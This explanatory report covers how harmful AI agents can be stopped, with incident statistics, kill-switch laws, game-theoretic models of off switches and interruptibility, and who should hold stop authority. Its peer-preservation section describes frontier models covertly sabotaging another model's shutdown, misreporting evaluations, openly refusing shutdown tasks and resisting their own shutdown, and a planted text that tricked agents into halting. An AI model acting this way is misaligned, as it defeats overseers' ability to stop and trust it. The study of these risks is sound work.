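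### When nobody runs the whole system

On the open internet, no operator can slow or pause every agent. A credential's issuer can't reliably tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid unless a central service stays in touch with them all. If a harmful tool spreads through several public directories, each directory's operator can remove its copy, but none can stop the spread alone.

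Reid and colleagues point out that parts of a solution exist elsewhere. Exchanges have circuit breakers, software directories can restore earlier versions, and cybersecurity teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. But the operators of agent services have no forum to agree on a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it started a halt that interrupted other companies' business.

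Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left.

Without such a group, an organisation can still limit its own agents' spending and actions and refuse to deal with agents whose principals it can't identify. These measures reduce the harm to that organisation, but they don't stop a stranger's agent from operating elsewhere.

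### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out how often stops happen, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them independently for the other 1,400. Perez set the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the full set, and personally decided disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

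In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or another executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

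Cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers are the closest to the kill switches described above, and they occurred in about 3% of incidents.

The 80% figure isn't the failure rate of attempts to stop AI, because the database is likely to miss successful ones. It includes some near-harms, but a stop that quietly prevents any harm is unlikely to be reported. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded the incident as having no stop.

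Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked legal authority, as when a court or agency had no clear power to act, and 126 lacked the technology. But among systems that act over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of agent that platforms host.

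The finding about missing authority is less certain than the finding that stops were rare. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. They were also sometimes wrong when they agreed. Perez reviewed 24 such cases, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and five needed correcting. The count of 506 also depends on classifying cases of harm from deepfakes and similar content as a lack of legal authority. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms can't reliably detect such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

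### What the law requires

In the same work, Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. That proportion slightly understates how common such requirements are in law, because the forty include company policies and voluntary standards, which can't impose legal duties, and thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots. If those thirteen counted as one entry, the result would be seven of 28. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The others allow measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence. Some of the laws surveyed had been enacted but were not yet in force.

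Two American proposals would have gone further than existing US law. One is SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The other is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. They compare with the EU and Korean laws as follows:

| Law or bill | Who must build the switch | Who may use it | On what evidence |
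|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | The person whom the deploying business assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Nobody, though a minister may recommend one | Developers, providers or users, when a central government agency requires it | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models and, in some cases, operators of computing clusters | The developer or operator | For models, conditions the developer sets in advance |
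| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Large commercial developers | The developer, including when Homeland Security orders it | For an order, a serious incident as defined in the bill |

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is easier to picture for a machine than for an agent. If an agent has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement, stopping it then leaves the customer without a flight.

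A business that deploys a high-risk system must also suspend it if the business has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. But the provider writes the instructions, and the business usually can't inspect the model, so it may not recognise the risk. If another company puts its own name on the system or changes it substantially, that company takes over the provider's duties, although the original provider may still be running the model.

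Under EU law, no public authority may press an AI system's stop button itself. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a system or disable its use, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and if the provider refuses, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers may work against a product with a persistent defect, but they are far too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

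Korea's law gives the state a more direct power by letting the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might require a shutdown where no such function exists. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act first. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement the emergency shutdown. It also lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

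SB 1047 dealt more thoroughly with what a shutdown should cover. It would have required a developer to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every modified version the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left the developer to decide when to shut a model down.

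### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a US authority power over AI systems in operation, which Perez describes as a first among American proposals. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill exempts anyone who runs or supplies a model only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use.

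The bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company ordered to stop would also have to preserve the model and the records of its activity for investigators to study.

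TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two kinds of incident that could lead to an order, a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The second is easier to verify, but an order issued at that point can prevent only further harm. The first could let the government act before anyone is hurt, but it is easier to dispute whether the developer has lost control.

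The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified as a loss of control, but the government would have faced the same obstacle as Hugging Face, since nobody knew until July 20 that the agents were OpenAI's.

By early October 2026, the bill had one co-sponsor and the House had referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

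US states have so far concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. But neither law lets that authority stop the model, so the authority would have to rely on the developer or another law.

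### A stop without a law made for it

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, one of which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The Commerce Department treated the order as an export control but did not publish it or state its precise legal basis. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine new models before release, and had expressly declined to authorise a compulsory one.

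Perez reports that Anthropic complied but disputed how the government used its power. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would provide such a process for some emergencies. It probably wouldn't have covered this one, because the government cited a way around the models' safeguards rather than an incident in which a model escaped control or caused serious damage.

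The restart had no established procedure either. Access returned in stages once Anthropic had trained a new filter. Perez found no law in force that specifies who may allow a stopped AI system to resume, or on what evidence. Because the order was unpublished, Anthropic's customers couldn't know what would end the suspension or when.

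## AI systems asked to shut down other AI systems

Most kill switches leave the decision to a person, who may be too slow. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for making groups of interacting AI agents safer, suggests letting automated overseers stop agents in some cases, because the overseers can react much faster than a person. This works only if the overseer carries out the stop and the agent being stopped doesn't resist.

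### The peer-preservation experiment

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would complete a task that led to another model's shutdown. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covered eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5).

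Each model played a "critic" agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In four of the six scenarios, the critic had to assess a peer agent, and company policy was to shut down any agent that did badly. In the other two, it had to clear or move files on a server that held the peer's model. The researchers chose the data so that doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown, and they never told the critic to protect the peer.

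The critic also had a record of its dealings with the peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes this record as 47 rounds of trust games, in which players gain by cooperating. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1.

All eight models interfered with the shutdown in some runs. They interfered more often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but also did so for peers they recognised as uncooperative. Most acted covertly. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is less dangerous than a false report because the operator knows that the shutdown hasn't happened and can carry it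 out another way.

### How often models interfered

The 99% figure is the highest among many combinations of model, scenario and history. Other rates were far lower, including those for OLMo-3-7B, a small open model tested in a replication called *Peer Preservation in LLMs*:

| Behaviour | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled a cooperative peer's shutdown | Gemini 3 Flash | 99.7% |
| Disabled its own shutdown when a peer was present, on average | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
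| Disabled its own shutdown with no peer present | Gemini 3 Pro | 1% |
| Protected a peer, averaged over four kinds of interference and all three histories | OLMo-3-7B | About 4% |

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment on four models, also found that a peer's presence made some models protect themselves more. The rate of self-protection rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models overrode the shutdown, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully.

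The replication tested five of the original eight models and found the same trend in most scenarios: models interfered more when the peer was more cooperative. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup and also got different results, possibly because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% rate came from this model, so it may describe a version that is no longer available.

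### Loyalty, role-play or confusion

One objection is that the scenarios read like fiction, so a model that has learned from human stories may be continuing one in which a character saves a trusted colleague. Potter and colleagues accept role-play as a possible explanation. Other possibilities are that safety training gave the models too broad an idea of harm, or that the models have a real inclination to preserve their peers. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers as also suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity".

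In the replication, the four models tested protected a human employee who would be fired for a low score about as often as they protected an AI peer. A general reluctance to harm a colleague explains this result better than solidarity among AIs does.

Some of the behaviour could also be ordinary caution, since a careful administrator might copy a large and apparently irreplaceable file before clearing a server. The follow-up therefore includes a comparison in which a customer database replaces the peer's model. In both cases, company policy makes clear that the file is no longer needed.

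Another objection is that small changes in wording can greatly change the results. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues) found that some models interfered with their own shutdown up to 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly and found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

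Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts, unlike some earlier ones, didn't stress the importance of completing the task. But the standard prompt told the critic that it needed no permission and should keep working until nothing was left to do. The follow-up includes runs without this text. Other runs use real company names, explicit instructions not to interfere, peers from other model families, or a history of chats about subjects such as the weather instead of trust games.

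The researchers also reproduced the interference in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that companies use to run agents. In 16 of these runs, the agent noticed that the file supposedly containing the peer was almost empty. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but an agent might also suspect a test without showing it.

In 99% of the replication's transcripts where Kimi K2.5 interfered, another model judged that Kimi had recognised a conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead, so simple confusion doesn't explain all of the interference.

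Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. That is true for an operator deciding whether to trust one of these models as an overseer today, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. A clearer prompt may fix a problem of wording, but probably not a general reluctance to harm colleagues.

The critic and its peer worked for the same company, so these experiments don't show how a model would treat another company's agent. It might have less reason to protect an unfamiliar one. But months of successful dealings with a supplier's agent would give it the kind of cooperative history that raised the rates in the experiment.

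Operators can rely less on the overseer's goodwill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't tamper with them. The stop mechanism could also sit outside the overseer's reasoning loop. The overseer would report what it observed, and conventional software would stop the other agent if the report met a preset condition. The overseer could still misreport, as some critics did, so operators would need to test it periodically on cases with known answers.

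### The off-switch game

An overseer that carries out its orders may still face an agent that resists. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot works for a human but is unsure what the human wants. It has a plan, and three choices:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch.
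- It can propose the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan will benefit the human by 10 units and a 40% chance that it will harm the human by 10 units. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what the plan is worth will allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch enabled, even though it thinks its plan is probably good.

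If *U* is the value of the plan to the human and E means the average over the robot's beliefs, the advantage of waiting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human always chooses correctly, a robot never does worse in expectation by letting the human decide whether to switch it off than by deciding for itself. It does better whenever it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad, and gains nothing by waiting if it is certain.

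But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot were 90% sure of its plan, *e* would have to be below 10%. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's plan is.

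Sometimes bypassing the human is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that overestimates its own judgement would also override competent adults. A less certain robot has more reason to wait for a human's decision, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing.

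The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could find this out another way, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself. Later papers restate the game more formally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the plan's value as something the human knows and the robot doesn't. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals their preferences to the robot, which then chooses what to do.

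### When someone else holds the switch

The result depends on the robot working for the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human for later work, but the same example shows what changes:

| Who holds the switch | When that person stops the robot | Average value of waiting to the robot's principal |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's principal | When the plan would harm the principal | 6 |
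| A stranger with unrelated interests | Half the time, whether or not the plan is good for the principal | 1 |
| A rival | When the plan would benefit the principal | −4 |

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot would wait for its principal but bypass the stranger and the rival. Like a random power failure, the stranger's stops give the robot no information about what its principal wants.

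A contract or law can change this by making the principal pay when its robot ignores a legitimate stop. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 unit makes waiting for the stranger better than bypassing the switch. No penalty, however large, would make the robot wait for the rival, because switching itself off would be better. Designers could also include avoiding harm to outsiders in the robot's goal. A stranger's stop would then be useful evidence if strangers usually stopped plans that would hurt them.

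Sometimes the owners of two systems have the same interests. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can accept a restriction from another airliner's system because a collision would be a disaster for both owners. An agent buying scarce goods has no such reason to obey a competing buyer.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a robot that reasons about what its principal wants. A simpler machine could resist interruption because it has learned that interruptions reduce its rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring the most reward. If an operator often interrupts it in one place, it may learn to avoid that place, and therefore the operator.

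In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as one that learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The agent should still stop when interrupted, but interruptions shouldn't change what it tries to do.

Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 units by taking a short route, but an operator stops it halfway on half of its trips, and it then earns nothing. A detour that avoids the operator always earns 7. A learning method called SARSA judges each action by what the robot actually does next, including any forced stop. It values the short route at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Another method, Q-learning, judges each action by the best action available next. Its update rule is

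*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*y*, *a′*)]

Here *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *x*, *r* is the reward, *y* is the next situation, *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is the weight on later rewards. The best action at the halfway point is to carry on, which is worth 10, so with *γ* set to 1 the robot values the short route at 10 and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough, and that a modified version of SARSA can be too.

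### Interrupting one of several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is not enough when several agents learn together. Its example is two automated cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps both cars moving. When Adam needs to brake on a snowy road, he can't do so safely.

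Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the interruptions to Adam's car. Adam could also exploit this by braking in a pattern that teaches Bob's car a dangerous habit.

El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for avoiding the problem. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what they learn from a given action must not depend on interruptions. If every agent can see all the others' actions, Q-learning meets the second condition because each agent can attribute the result to the right combination of actions.

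An agent that sees only its own actions can't tell when interruptions to another agent have changed its rewards. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random a fifth of the time, so it picks 0 in 10% of rounds. If B's operator interrupts it in nine rounds out of ten and forces it to choose 1, B picks 0 in only 1% of rounds. Choosing 0 then earns A a reward only a tenth as often as before.

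The solution is to signal every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. If the agents belong to different companies, this would mean telling a competitor's agents about every interruption, which a company might not want to do. The decision to interrupt also can't depend on the action's result. If an operator interrupted only after bad results, discarding those steps would teach the agents that bad results never happen.

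To explore enough, agents in the proof sometimes ignore an interruption during training. Otherwise, constant interruptions could prevent them from trying other actions. Under one schedule that meets the exploration condition, an agent could ignore up to 14% of interruptions at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. El Mhamdi and colleagues chose this schedule for operators who interrupt all the time, and they expect that real systems could obey sooner. Even so, this training should be done in a simulator, where ignoring an interruption does no harm.

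### What this means for language-model agents

The theorems about interruption don't directly apply to agents built on language models. They assume that an agent can observe its whole situation and stores a separate value for each action in each situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks, which language models use, for later work. A neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others, so interruptions could affect its behaviour in situations where nobody interrupted it.

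The theorems also cover only what an agent learns from interruptions. A language model may have picked up ideas about shutdown from its training text, and it can read about a planned shutdown in a file. The critics in Potter and colleagues' experiment interfered after reading such files, even though the experiment included no training on interruptions.

The off-switch game has a different limitation. It assumes that the machine aims to do what its principal wants and reasons correctly about its uncertainty. Developers can try for this, but training a language model doesn't guarantee it. Neither theory covers cases where one machine has to stop another.

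### Overseers that stop too readily

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and stop harmless agents. Potter and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to detect this. The correct outcome was always the peer's shutdown, so a critic that failed every peer would have had a perfect record. Training an overseer only on cases like these could teach it to stop agents indiscriminately, so it also needs cases in which the peer should be left running.

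There is little direct evidence of how often AI overseers stop harmless agents. The closest measurement is from KillBench, where a planted text called AutoGuard cut harmless agents' successes by nearly three quarters. Those agents were stopping their own work, but similar text in another agent's logs may also mislead an overseer.

Even a low error rate can be too high if the overseer checks every action. Suppose it wrongly stops a harmless agent in one check out of 1,000, and a task takes 500 actions. If the errors are independent, it will stop about 39% of harmless tasks before they finish (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). To keep this below 1%, it could make only about one error in 50,000 checks. The errors may instead cluster because the overseer repeatedly flags the same harmless behavior. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but the same agents would be stopped repeatedly.

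False stops do less harm if the agent can resume. In this example, an agent that resumes each time is falsely stopped an average of once every two tasks. If a person takes ten minutes to clear each stop, the average delay is five minutes per task. Ending the agent at each false stop would instead lose 39% of the tasks.

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends procedures for resuming safely when a stop turns out to be unwarranted. Restarting the program may not be enough if, for example, the agent had reserved goods that another buyer took during the pause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. That helps with a half-finished database change, but the other buyer may refuse to return the goods.

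## Who should hold the authority to stop

A system's own principal could hold the authority to stop it. So could the party it is harming, the operator of the venue where the two meet, a public authority, or an AI overseer acting for any of these. Each has held such a power in at least one earlier case:

| Case | Holder | Trigger | Speed | Reversal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, July 19 | The agents' principal | An alert from its monitoring | Five and a half hours until staff began | Whenever OpenAI chooses | OpenAI, then METR |
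| Hugging Face's lockout | The party being harmed | Signs of an intrusion | About two days | New credentials and rebuilt servers | Little need, since it acted on its own systems |
| TCAS advisory | Equipment on the other aircraft at risk | Time until the aircraft meet | Seconds | A minute or so | Accident investigators |
| Single-stock pause | Venue operator | Price at the edge of its band | 15 seconds | Five minutes or more | Anyone with market data |
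| Railway's suspension | Venue operator | An unpublished automated flag | Automatic | Nearly ten hours to full service | Railway's emergency ticket |
| PlugX removal | Public authority | Malware on the computer | Eleven months from discovery to the first US warrant | None | A judge, in advance |
| Order to Anthropic | Public authority | A way around the safeguards | Same day | 19 days | No set procedure |
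| Peer-preservation experiment | AI overseer | Usually a poor score for the other agent | Immediate, if the overseer complied | Not tested | The researchers |

Only the aircraft and the exchange have a stop that takes effect within seconds and a trigger that outsiders can check. People chose both triggers long beforehand, so nobody has to judge blame during the emergency. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the FBI had to interpret evidence before acting, which took between hours and months. Google and the Commerce Department acted faster, but on grounds that the target couldn't have checked in advance, and the effects lasted much longer than a trading pause.

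### Opposite biases

A system's principal usually knows the most about the system. The principal has the logs, knows what the task is for and can stop parts that outsiders can't see. It also bears the losses from a mistaken stop, so it has a reason to be careful.

But the agent's principal may suffer little of the harm. In the earlier example, disabling a harmful agent prevents 100 units of harm, any disablement loses 4 units, and disabling a harmless agent loses another 20, so the agent should be disabled once the probability that it is harmful exceeds 20%. Suppose only 10 of the 100 units would fall on the principal. If the principal ignored the rest, it would wait until it was 80% sure the agent was harmful (24/30). If all the harm fell on other people, it would never stop the agent.

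Perez sees this conflict in AI developers, who design the tests of their own models and have a financial and legal stake in keeping them running. EU law gives developers a further advantage, because a business that has a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider first and the authority afterwards. Perez would have the business tell both at once.

The party being harmed errs in the other direction, by stopping agents too readily. It often notices the damage first and has a strong reason to act quickly. But if it bears the harm and the loss from acting, and none of the extra loss from a false stop, it will disable an agent once the chance that the agent is harmful reaches 4% (4/100). At a 10% chance, it expects to gain 6 units by stopping the agent, while everyone together expects to lose 12.

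The monitor in the earlier example flagged about 110 agents, of which about 10 were harmful. A stopper with this bias would disable them all and count a gain of about 551 units, when the true result would be a loss of about 1,447. It could make this error in good faith by leaving out losses that someone else bears.

### What the law allows in an emergency

The law has long let people act against someone else's property when they can't wait for a court. Kesan, writing about companies that hack back, gives examples including reasonable force to defend property, repossession, and "summary abatement", which means ending a nuisance without suing first.

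The German Civil Code, in the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, sets out limits that would suit automated systems:

- People may damage or destroy another person's thing to avert a danger that the thing itself poses. The damage must be necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. For example, someone might pull down a neighbour's burning shed to save a house.
- People may seize property to protect a legal claim only if the authorities can't help in time and waiting could defeat the claim or make it much harder to enforce. They must then normally ask a court to approve the seizure, and return the property if the request is late or fails.
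- Anyone who uses this kind of self-help by mistake must pay damages, even if the mistake wasn't careless.

Someone who acts justifiably can also owe compensation for the damage. In November 1905, a storm caught the steamship Reynolds at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. No tug would come and leaving would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the lines as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Two judges dissented, arguing that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of such accidents.

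The court also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a boat tied up at a private dock without permission during a storm. The dock owner's representative untied it, and it drifted ashore. The dock owner had to pay for the damage, even though he would normally have had the right to keep strangers away. Similarly, a company usually has the right to cut off an intruding agent, but this case suggests an exception when doing so would put someone in danger.

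The Minnesota court distinguished the dock from property that is itself the source of the danger. A hijacked cloud server can be both, because the hijacked program is the danger, but other customers whose programs share the hardware are in the dock owner's position. A defender who disabled the whole server could fairly be required to compensate them, even if disabling it was the right decision.

It is doubtful whether US law allows any of this for computers. In 2003 the lawyer Curtis Karnow suggested treating an attacking computer as a nuisance. He told OODA Loop that nuisance law lets a victim enter without permission, stop the nuisance and sue for the expense. But according to *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege*, a law review article on networks of hijacked computers, the federal anti-hacking law would still apply to a counterattack that state law excused. *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*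 replies that judges have generally recognised self-defence and defence of property even where a statute doesn't mention them. *More on the "Hacking Back" Defense* doubts that federal criminal law has a general defence of property, or that it would cover computer intrusions. Because the question is still open, a company that relied on the defence would risk prosecution.

The analogy also has a practical weakness. Someone who pulls down a burning shed can see what is being destroyed, but a defender who disables a hijacked computer often can't, and so can't judge whether the damage is proportionate.

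### Making the stopper pay

Liability can correct a victim's bias by making the victim count the cost of a false stop. If the stopper expects to pay *L* after disabling a harmless agent, it will act when the chance that the agent is harmful exceeds

(*L* + 4) / (100 + *L*)

With *L* set to the true extra loss of 20, the threshold returns to 20%. Other arrangements move it:

| Arrangement | The stopper disables above |
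|---|---|
| No liability | 4% |
| Only half of those wrongly stopped recover their loss | 13% |
| The stopper pays the full loss | 20% |
| The stopper pays three times the loss | 40% |
| The stopper pays the full loss but gets only 30 of the 100 units of benefit | 48% |

Triple damages would deter justified stops whenever the chance of harm was between 20% and 40%. Ordinary damages can also deter them if one company's action protects many others. A company that disabled an agent attacking a hundred firms would bear all the legal risk but receive only a fraction of the benefit. The other firms could share the cost, or a public fund could pay for mistakes that a careful company would also have made.

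Liability also requires a stopper that the owner can identify and that can afford to pay. Welchia's anonymous author was neither.

### Venue operators and public authorities

The operator of a shared venue is a good choice to hold the authority for short stops with published triggers. It can see all the participants at once and can often stop them in seconds. Participants can accept the operator's rules before they join, and the operator can pause everyone without first deciding who is to blame.

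The operator of a venue, such as an exchange or a cloud company, is a worse judge of individual cases. An exchange earns money from trading and a cloud company from its customers, so each has some reason to avoid stopping a large client. An operator that also competes with its participants may have a reason to stop them too often. Its contract may limit what it owes for a mistake, and it may owe nothing to people affected indirectly, such as Railway's customers. It also can't stop what an agent does outside the venue.

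A public authority can be independent of both sides, compel them to obey, and act before the evidence is complete. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. But an authority usually learns of a problem late and depends on others to carry out its orders. In a case from Perez's study, a driverless taxi pulled away from the San Francisco police officer who had stopped it in 2022. *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege* adds that leaving all counterattacks to government agencies would stretch their resources.

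The EU AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system between private parties and national authorities. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which they inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

Perez proposes an emergency power to order companies that host models, rent out computing power or carry agents' requests to stop a specific activity. Each order would identify the activity, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. The order would expire soon unless the authority showed again that it was needed, and those affected could have it reviewed promptly. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act includes some of these safeguards. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though it would have to obey in the meantime. The government would have to answer within five days, and the company could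 then go to a federal appeals court. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

### AI overseers

An AI overseer is fast, but it is only as impartial as its instructions. If an overseer working for the victim isn't penalised for false stops, training will push it towards the 4% threshold. One working for the agent's principal may be just as biased towards waiting. An AI overseer can't pay damages or lose a licence, so whoever deploys it has to remain liable.

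An overseer can also misreport what it sees, as some models did when a truthful report would have led to a peer's shutdown. Perez cites a safety policy in which Anthropic warns that future AI systems might do much of the work behind its risk assessments and be able to hide evidence. Anthropic asks for very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence. Such standards would be no better a safeguard against an AI overseer that misreports.

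No holder is best on every count, so it makes sense to divide the authority according to how much damage a stop can do. A party under attack should be free to block access to its own systems and to request a short pause elsewhere. The venue operator should be able to impose that pause when a published condition is met. An independent authority should then confirm or lift the pause within hours, and only that authority should be able to disable a system for longer against its principal's wishes. This follows the German rule on seized property, under which people may act first but must quickly get a court's approval or give the property back.

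### When each side can disable the other

This arrangement needs someone with power over both parties. Two companies whose automated defences can disable each other may have nobody in that position. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with company A's listed first:

| | B refrains | B disables A |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A disables B** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Both do best if neither strikes. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 3*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 8*q* − 5, from refraining and 2*q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 3, from striking. Refraining is better only if *q* is more than two thirds. At 60% confidence, A should strike, even though it prefers peace and thinks B probably does too.

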